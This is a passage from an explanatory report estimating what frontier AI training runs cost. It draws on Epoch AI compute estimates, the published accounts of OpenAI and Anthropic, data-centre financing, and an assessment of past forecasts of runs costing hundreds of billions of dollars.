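The hours also seem a little low for Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the run. To do that much arithmetic in the time, H100s would have had to average about 57 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed, above the usual 30 to 50 per cent. xAI may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, or one of the numbers may be somewhat off.

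In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month. In July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. If costs had kept growing at their earlier rate, it would have been about 18 times the cost of GPT-4, or some $740 million. Either cost growth has slowed or the more expensive runs are missing from the data.

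The second explanation is quite plausible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Some outside observers guess that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the figure for Grok 4. On H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed and $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.8 billion, or less on newer chips.

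### GPT-4.5, worked through

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP total, so it used the simpler formula. It traced the run to a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and estimated from satellite images and an outside analysis that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, which Epoch AI translates into 90 to 165 days. For the price it allowed $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The extremes are far apart:

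40,000 × 90 × 24 × $1.50 ≈ $130 million

100,000 × 165 × 24 × $3 ≈ $1.2 billion

Neither is likely, since all three inputs would have to be low together or high together. Epoch AI gives each input an 80 per cent chance of falling within its range. If the errors are independent and log-normally distributed (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the middle estimate is about $390 million, with an 80 per cent chance that the true cost was between about $205 million and $750 million. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of chips.

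Test scores suggest a much smaller run. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the computation implied by the middle hardware estimate. Under the assumptions used for Llama, that much computation would cost about $90 million, which is less than the low extreme.

The most likely reason for the gap is that GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Estimating spending from test scores will understate the cost of a disappointing model, so the hardware evidence deserves more weight here.

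In April 2024 Amodei predicted that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. GPT-4.5 could have cost that much only if most of the inputs to Epoch AI's estimate were near the top of their ranges.

### Why GPT-5 took less

Until GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT model used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in post-training.

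Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found techniques for training so-called reasoning models that made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could now cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million and $2 million. These figures are illustrative, not actual costs. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million and GPT-4.5 slightly less.

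This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model. Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle was time. The techniques require many experiments and much carefully made training material, and each experiment takes longer on a bigger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including the experiments, probably took more compute overall.

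Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. While post-training uses 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, a developer can increase it tenfold with little effect on the total cost. By one estimate, developers can do this every four months. After eight months, post-training would cost as much as pre-training, and another tenfold increase would multiply the total cost by more than five. From then on, further gains from increasing post-training would require much larger runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It said that a shortage of good data, or of realistic tasks for reinforcement learning, could delay the return to growth.

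OpenAI has since released models under the GPT-6 name, but too little is public about their training to tell whether the prediction came true. Other companies' models provide only indirect evidence. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend gave about 30 such models by the start of 2027, counting only models that developers announce and whose compute analysts can estimate. Chip supply is unlikely to be the obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Half of that shipment, used for 100 days at $2 per H100-hour, could support a $4.8 billion training run.

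GPT-5 shows that a more expensive final training run doesn't always produce a better model. Its final run was smaller than one OpenAI had finished less than a year earlier, but it produced a more useful model. A rule based on the cost or size of the final run would have ranked the weaker model as the greater concern.

### How long a run can last

A developer can make a training run bigger by using more chips or by training for longer. Epoch AI studied 38 frontier language models published since 2020 and found that their training time had grown about 1.4 times a year. Longer training had accounted for about a third of the growth in the size of runs since 2018.

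This can't continue indefinitely, because waiting has benefits too. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts earlier, it gets more days of computing but commits itself to older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together these improvements compound at a continuous rate of

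g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year

A run of L years that uses the technology available at its start then achieves an amount of effective computation proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's central estimate for the longest sensible run is the same, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 14 months. If the trend continues, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is possible.

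The limit on a run's length is economic, so a company with an unusual reason to keep going could exceed it. Engineers can also add new chips partway through a run, which weakens the reason to wait for better ones. But spreading a $300 billion run over several years would be a poor use of the money, since a competitor could start later with better technology and finish first. So a run that expensive would need an enormous number of chips at the same time.

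### Runs that outsiders can't see

Epoch AI looks for large models among new releases, high scores on public tests and popular downloads. This search misses models that companies keep to themselves and large runs that they abandon, even though the chips cost just as much whether or not the model turns out well.

Cottier and colleagues tried to allow for failures and experiments by assuming that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. They based this range on older models such as GPT-3 and BLOOM. The multiple may be higher now, since Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Some of the rest went on basic research and on models that OpenAI had yet to release, so only part of it was spent on failures.

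The prices paid per chip-hour are private, which adds another source of error, since assuming $3 instead of $1.50 doubles the estimate for any run. Cottier and colleagues also leave out the cost of acquiring training data and of the data-centre buildings. With all these gaps, a run several times as expensive as Grok 4 could easily have gone unnoticed. An undisclosed run ten times as expensive as Grok 4 would have cost about $5 billion, still only a sixtieth of $300 billion.

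### What $300 billion would buy

Running the calculation in reverse shows how far $300 billion is from anything in the record. At $2 an hour, it buys 150 billion H100-hours. To use them in six months, a developer would need

150 billion ÷ 4,380 hours ≈ 34 million H100s

Stretching the run to 8.6 months would lower the number to about 24 million. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the computation comes to

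150 × 10⁹ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

That is over 400 times the figure for Grok 4 and about 10,000 times the figure for GPT-4. OpenAI has historically used 100 times as much computation for each new generation, so by that measure it would be two generations beyond GPT-4.

Stanford HAI puts the world's total AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022. The six-month run would need twice that, or about 34 million. The estimate dates from early 2026 at the latest. At that growth rate, capacity doubles in about seven months, so the world may well have more than 34 million H100-equivalents by now. But even after a full year of growth, the run would need about 60 per cent of the world's AI chips to work together on one model for half a year.

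Thirty-four million H100s would draw about 43 gigawatts, more than the 29.6 gigawatts that Stanford HAI gives as the power capacity of all AI data centres in 2025. This assumes that each chip draws about 1.26 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, which was the average for Grok 4 on Epoch AI's figures. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, and they would also let $300 billion buy more than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

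## What company accounts and data-centre spending show

A developer's accounts cover even the training runs it kept secret, so no single run could have cost more than the developer's total computing bill. Outsiders knew little about these bills until 2026, when a journalist obtained OpenAI's accounts and Anthropic published its own before selling shares to the public.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing

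OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Ed Zitron, an independent journalist, saw the company's audited accounts and says the Financial Times verified them. Of the total, $19.18 billion went to research and development and $7.5 billion to "cost of revenue", the accounting term for the cost of supplying paying customers.

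Neither figure covers computing alone, since research and development normally includes researchers' pay. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, are a better guide to its computing costs. They came to $17.2 billion, including $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue. Press reports put all of OpenAI's cloud spending that year at about $16 billion, so its payments to other cloud companies were probably small.

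OpenAI expected to spend about three times as much in 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that its computing would cost $50 billion that year, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*. It isn't clear what Brockman was counting. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI-Infrastruktur* points out that the sum could include reserved capacity and the cost of serving customers as well as research.

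Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, which a company must publish before it offers shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It spent another $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to the Indian newspaper The Tribune's report on an updated prospectus, bringing the nine-month total to $18.85 billion.

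Part of the jump in costs reflects higher prices. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of computing in the third quarter under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wants to replace these deals with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open.

To get that capacity, Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases. The contracts cover everything Anthropic does with its chips, and some last until 2036, so the total is not the price of a training run. Anthropic expects to incur about half of it, $447.5 billion, before December 2030.

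Some of Anthropic's commitments are much firmer than others. It must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, even if it leaves the chips idle. It will also pay about $161.2 billion in rent under five-year TPU leases arranged with Broadcom. The deal with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) accounts for up to $120.5 billion of the commitments, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

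### Separating training from inference

Neither company's accounts give the cost of training runs. Zitron thinks OpenAI's $10.59 billion research payment to Microsoft most likely covers training, and Jacobs interprets the research line similarly in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. But final training runs are only part of research computing, so they must have cost less than $10.59 billion.

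Even the split between research and inference is uncertain. Research accounts for about 62 per cent of the payments to Microsoft, whereas Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. The figures may differ because a company has some choice about where in its accounts to put the cost of answering non-paying users.

Anthropic treats its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides them. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. This leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

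OpenAI's own use of its models is also inference, and it may be growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. As models do more of the research, a larger share of research spending will go to running existing models.

Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have disclosed more. Both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents separate research computing from inference. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025. Epoch used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The total of $6.8 billion is close to the $7.3 billion that the Wall Street Journal later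 took from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This supports Epoch's estimate of the total but doesn't confirm how Anthropic divided it.

### The final run's share of research computing

In 2024, about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing went on final training runs. Denain and Wu used the Chinese documents to test whether that share was unusual. They compared each company's reported spending on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models it released. Because companies pay for computing months before a release, they used spending from a year that began one quarter earlier, so MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 was compared with the models it released in 2025.

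| Developer | Research computing over about a year | Share on final runs | Implied cost of all final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

To calculate the numerator, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP for each model and converted it to dollars at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the price and the chips' utilisation. Each time, they used the same values for every model. This is sensible because a company that paid more than expected for one run probably paid more for the others too. It also means that the errors for different models don't cancel out.

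The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. That figure is too low because the research total still includes the cost of developing those models. The Z.ai share is probably too high. The company's documents give only the fees it paid to outside suppliers, so the research total leaves out computing on hardware it owned.

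All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because developers work hard to keep chips busy during a final run, whereas chips often sit idle between experiments or while engineers fix a failed job.

A company behind the frontier can learn which methods work from papers, rumours and rivals' products, and so skip many failed experiments. It can also train on a rival's outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to do this. If followers save on experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research computing. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu don't draw a conclusion from three companies.

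In the extreme case, a company that already knew everything OpenAI learned in 2024 could repeat that year's final runs for a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing. MiniMax did not come close to this saving, because it spent more than three-quarters of its research computing budget on work other than final runs. Still, if an expensive project produced a dangerous ability, its total cost would be a poor guide to how long rivals would take to match it, because that total includes the first developer's exploratory research, and rivals may need to pay for little more than the final run.

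If the 2024 share still held for OpenAI in 2026, and half of its $50 billion went on research, its final runs would together cost about $2.4 billion. At MiniMax's share, they would cost about $5.7 billion. Both assumptions could be wrong, but even if final runs took all of that research spending, they would cost only $25 billion.

### What a data centre costs and can train

Data-centre spending is much larger than any developer's computing bill. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure on AI would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that these companies' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70 per cent a year. At that rate, the $413 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent in 2025 would grow to $702 billion in 2026, which is consistent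 with Axios' figure.

Some data-centre spending goes on future leases and power contracts, or on maintaining existing systems, and adds no chips that a developer could use for training now. Epoch AI expected companies' total capital expenditure on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

The largest AI data centres now need around a gigawatt of power. Building a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion, and operating it costs another $0.9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership. For $300 billion, a company could build almost eight such sites.

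A run uses up only a small part of this. Suppose a developer fills a one-gigawatt site with a single run for 100 days, and the whole site loses value at 32 per cent a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues use for computing hardware:

$38 billion × 0.32 × 100/365 ≈ $3.3 billion

$0.9 billion × 100/365 ≈ $0.25 billion

The run costs about $3.6 billion, less than a tenth of the price of the site. Even this estimate is too high, because buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips.

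In December 2025 the largest data centre was Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the site could repeat the training of GPT-4 about 23 times a month, or around 70 times in the 90 to 100 days the original took. One run using the whole site for that long would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run on record.

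Lee expected Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, to have more than double Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026. By the end of 2027, he expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to have capacity for over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. A $300 billion run would need about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. That would take 36 years at the Atlanta site and nearly four at the Wisconsin site. Lee assumed 16-bit arithmetic throughout, so a run that used faster 8-bit arithmetic would finish sooner.

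SpaceXAI has been aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. Using all of them for 100 days would cost $6.7 billion at $2 an hour each. The site would cost about $70 billion if it cost as much per H100-equivalent as Amazon's site in New Carlisle, and probably less with newer chips. A developer that wanted a $100 billion cluster would therefore have to link several of the largest sites.

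### Who pays for the building

The largest cloud companies have so far paid for most of their data centres with cash from their businesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Any spending above that cash flow has to come from borrowing, investors or savings.

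Anthropic has relied on lenders who deal with it only indirectly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Investors led by the fund manager Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal. That company buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they never have much more at risk than the value of the chips installed.

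Lenders had little evidence of how a company as young as Anthropic would cope with a bad year, so Broadcom, which profits when it sells more TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest protected part of the debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 per cent. Some of the difference is because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

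Other lenders provided about $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Together, the TPUs and buildings come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. The true figure is somewhat lower, and closer to Epoch AI's general estimate of $38 billion, because the TPU deal covers more than one gigawatt.

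On the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Broadcom announced a further deal of the same kind worth $63 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Such deals pay for chips that have to bring in rent for years. If Anthropic used a $35 billion cluster for one run and then left it idle, it would still owe most of five years' rent. The lenders are betting that demand for computing will continue, and most of that demand has to come from customers who use the models.

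### Who uses the chips

The leading AI developers use about half of the world's operating AI chips, or less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier AI division and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation took three months, about 16 million were in operation and the five developers used 38 per cent of them. If it took six months, about 12 million were in operation and their share was about half.

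Other companies use the rest to run models with public weights, generate images and sound, or do biological research. The developers' parent companies also use their chips for other things. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but in mid-2025 it was using around half of its computing to choose the posts and advertisements users see.

Google owns the most AI computing capacity, about a quarter of the world's total, or some 5 million H100-equivalents. It says about half of its computing for machine learning goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total, so it may well have had less computing than OpenAI.

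The leading developers' share of the world's computing capacity is probably rising. OpenAI quadrupled its capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. If the two largest users have 20 per cent today, and their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will reach 40 per cent in about two and a half years.

### A ceiling for 2026

A training run can't use more chip time than its developer has, so the developer's total spending on computing in a year limits what any run within that year could cost in chip time. If that total is below $100 billion, the least that could reasonably count as "hundreds of billions", no run that year cost that much in chip time, even if the company kept it secret.

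Where a developer doesn't publish its bill, the rental value of its fleet can stand in for it:

rental value for a year = H100-equivalents × 8,760 hours × price per hour

OpenAI's accounts provide a check on this method. Its fleet grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025, an average of about 900,000 if it grew at a steady percentage rate. At $2 per chip-hour, a year's use would cost $15.8 billion, not far below the $17.2 billion of spending with Microsoft in OpenAI's accounts. So $2 was about right for 2025. Prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, which makes $3 a reasonable upper figure.

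| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 (90% range) | A year's rent at $2 an hour | At the top of the range and $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | $31 billion | $57 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | $28 billion | $67 billion |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | $21 billion | $45 billion |
| Meta's frontier AI division | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | $17 billion | $43 billion |
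| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | $11 billion | $18 billion |

The fleet figures come from Epoch AI, and the rents are calculated using the formula. None of the developers could have carried out a $100 billion run with the chips it had at the end of 2025, even if it had used all of them for a year.

They added many more during 2026, so the best evidence for that year is the companies' own figures. Anthropic spent $18.85 billion on computing in the first nine months. Even if its bill doubled in the fourth quarter, it would spend less than $39 billion for the year. All of its computing from January 2025 to September 2026 cost about $26 billion, so a run that began in 2025 couldn't have cost $100 billion by then either. For OpenAI to spend $100 billion on one model, it would have to spend twice the $50 billion that Brockman expected and leave nothing for ChatGPT.

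A supplier's discount could make OpenAI's bill understate how much computing it uses. If OpenAI paid half the market rate, chips that rent for $100 billion a year would appear in its accounts as $50 billion. A discount that large is unlikely, because OpenAI's 2025 bill was slightly more than its chips would cost to rent at market rates.

Meta and SpaceXAI don't publish comparable bills, but the rental value of their fleets can be estimated. If each fleet quadruples at a steady rate over 2026, its average size for the year will be 3 ÷ ln 4, or about 2.16, times its starting size. At $2 an hour, the rental value for 2026 would be about $38 billion for Meta and $23 billion for SpaceXAI. With the largest fleet in Epoch AI's range and a price of $3, Meta's would reach $93 billion. That is close to $100 billion, but Meta would have to stop all other work on frontier AI to put it all into one training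 run.

Google is harder to rule out. If DeepMind's share of the chips also quadrupled, it would be worth about $60 billion in 2026 on the middle estimate, or $145 billion using the top of the range and a rental price of $3 an hour. Google could also move chips to DeepMind from the rest of the company. The 5 million H100-equivalents Google owned at the end of 2025 would cost $88 billion a year to rent at $2 an hour. If its fleet tripled during 2026, as the world's did in 2025, the rental cost for the year would be about $160 billion.

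Fleet size alone therefore doesn't exclude a $100 billion run at Google in 2026. The length of the run narrows the possibilities:

100 days: $100 billion ÷ (2,400 hours × $2) ≈ 21 million H100-equivalents

8.6 months: $100 billion ÷ (6,280 hours × $2) ≈ 8 million H100-equivalents

The first is more than Google could have had even if its fleet had tripled. The second is theoretically possible, but Google would have had to give most of its chips to one model for most of the year. It would have had to turn away many cloud customers, including Anthropic, whose Google contract began in April 2026, and run Search and YouTube on the remaining chips. Investors would have seen cloud revenue collapse. This is very unlikely to have happened unnoticed. That judgement depends on how Google would behave, whereas the case against such a run at Anthropic is based on a published bill. If Google disclosed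 how much computing DeepMind uses, as OpenAI has done for its own data centres, that could settle the question.

There could be other developers besides these five. Epoch AI doesn't know how much computing Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models, and a government could have a secret project. Any of them would need about 5.7 million H100-equivalents, more than Google owned at the end of 2025, running for a full year at $2 an hour each to spend $100 billion. A secret project on that scale would be hard to hide from chipmakers, though a cloud company could in principle take chips away from its customers.

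The argument is weaker if "cost" means the price of the hardware. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion buys about 2.6 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which would cost about $72 billion to build at that price. Some analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, worth roughly $190 billion to $230 billion. If either company linked half of that capacity for a single run, it would be training on about $100 billion of equipment, though there is no public evidence that either has tried this. The chip time for a 100-day run would still cost several billion dollars.

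All five developers can easily afford runs costing a few billion dollars in chip time, and any of them could have completed one without announcing it. The most they could spend on a single run will also rise. Anthropic's commitments up to December 2030 average a little over $100 billion a year for all its computing. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal projected about $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Once a company spends more than $100 billion a year on computing, its total spending no longer rules out a run costing that much, and ruling one out would require information about how the company divides its chips.

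## Forecasts of runs costing hundreds of billions

Most forecasts that mention hundreds of billions of dollars are about the price of hardware or several years of spending. Very few are about the cost of chip time for a single run. People often leave out this difference when they repeat the number.

### The forecasts of 2024

An early forecast of the cost of training runs came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* in February 2024 that each GPT model had cost 25 to 100 times as much as the one before. He took $2.5 billion as a rough guess for the next generation after GPT-4. Multiplying by 30 each time gave him $75 billion for the second generation after GPT-4 and about $2 trillion for the third. He was counting full generations, whatever OpenAI named its products.

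Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the largest training cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars and draw 1 gigawatt around 2026. He expected it to cost hundreds of billions and draw 10 gigawatts by about 2028, and to cost more than $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts by about 2030.

In April of that year, Dario Amodei told the journalist Ezra Klein that models cost about $100 million to train, that those then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that costs would be closer to $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*. On another podcast that year, he expected "ten or a hundred billion" in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027. Tom's Hardware took this to mean the cost of training one model in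 *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*.

In November, Amodei gave Lex Fridman a longer series of forecasts, which Data Center Dynamics quotes. He said most frontier companies were working at a scale of about $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. He expected that to rise to a few billion in 2025 and perhaps above $10 billion in 2026, and said that by 2027 companies would aim to build $100 billion clusters. The series starts with the cost of models and ends with the cost of clusters. A cluster costs roughly ten times as much as a 100-day run on it, so this switch could account for the whole increase from 2026 to 2027. The Marketing AI Institute's summary of the interview distinguishes the two, listing a $10 billion model in 2026 and a $100 billion cluster in 2027.

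### How they have turned out

Amodei's numbers have been too high as forecasts of what a single run costs. Grok 4's run in 2025 cost about $490 million, and the outside guess for the largest models of 2026 works out at $1.8 billion or less. A secret run could have cost $5 billion, but nothing public suggests that one did. His November 2024 starting point of $1 billion was better, since Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 (about $390 million) both fall within a factor of three of it. He was still optimistic the next year, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that "now we're getting to" $10 billion models.

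His hardware forecasts have been much better, since OpenAI or Anthropic could plausibly link $100 billion of equipment in 2027. It is less plausible that one model will use $100 billion of chip time that year, because training costs would have to grow about ninefold a year from Grok 4's to reach that level by the end of 2027.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was close to right, because the largest sites need about a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. His trillion-dollar estimate for a 100-gigawatt cluster looks too low, because it would cost $3.8 trillion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

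Alexander's $2.5 billion looks wrong as a prediction about GPT-5, whose final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but better as an estimate for a full generation, meaning a 100-fold increase in computation. A model with 100 times GPT-4's computation would take about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which no known run has reached. On H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $2.8 billion. The following generation would take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and cost $280 billion at the same prices. If computing per dollar kept growing by 35 per cent a year, that would fall to about $85 billion after four years, not far from his $75 billion.

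### Epoch AI's study of the limits

Alexander and Aschenbrenner mostly extended trends. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether physical limits would stop those trends. The computation used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030: the supplies of electricity, chips and data, and the time each training step takes. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that one company could put 10 to 40 per cent of the available power or chips into a single run.

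The power calculation starts from Llama, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. With servers, network and cooling, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts for the whole cluster. Epoch AI expected chips in 2030 to be four times as energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

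Epoch AI rounds this to 6 gigawatts. To estimate whether one company could get that much, it projected that American data centres would grow from 40 gigawatts of capacity to 90 by 2030, and that uses other than AI would need 60. The company with the most AI capacity might hold a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and use 80 per cent of its share for one run, or about 8 gigawatts. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts.

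Data works differently, because a bigger model needs more tokens as well as more arithmetic for each token. By a common rule of thumb, developers train on about 20 tokens for every weight. Combined with the rule of six operations per weight and token, this gives, for D tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore need about 800 trillion tokens. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text. Epoch AI estimated that growth of the web, plus images, video and sound, could supply 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030.

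The time limit exists because training is sequential. The model processes a batch of data, and the software must adjust the weights before the next batch can begin. Developers can use more chips by making each batch bigger, but past a certain size the extra data improves the model little, so they could not finish an arbitrarily large run in nine months even with unlimited chips.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
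|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time per training step | not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with power the most likely limit, followed by chips. It added that developers would have to be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in expanding AI over the coming years, but this figure is not an estimate of what a single run would cost.

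A run at the top of Epoch AI's trend would need hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but two rough calculations put the cost of the run itself in the tens of billions. In the first, six gigawatts of equipment at $38 billion per gigawatt would cost about $230 billion. If the equipment loses 32 per cent of its value a year and the run lasts 216 days, three times as long as Llama's, the run costs about $43 billion in lost value and $3 billion in operating costs. The second calculation starts from the run's $280 billion price on H100s, halves it for 8-bit arithmetic and allows for four years of falling chip prices, which gives $42 billion.

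### How the study's assumptions have fared

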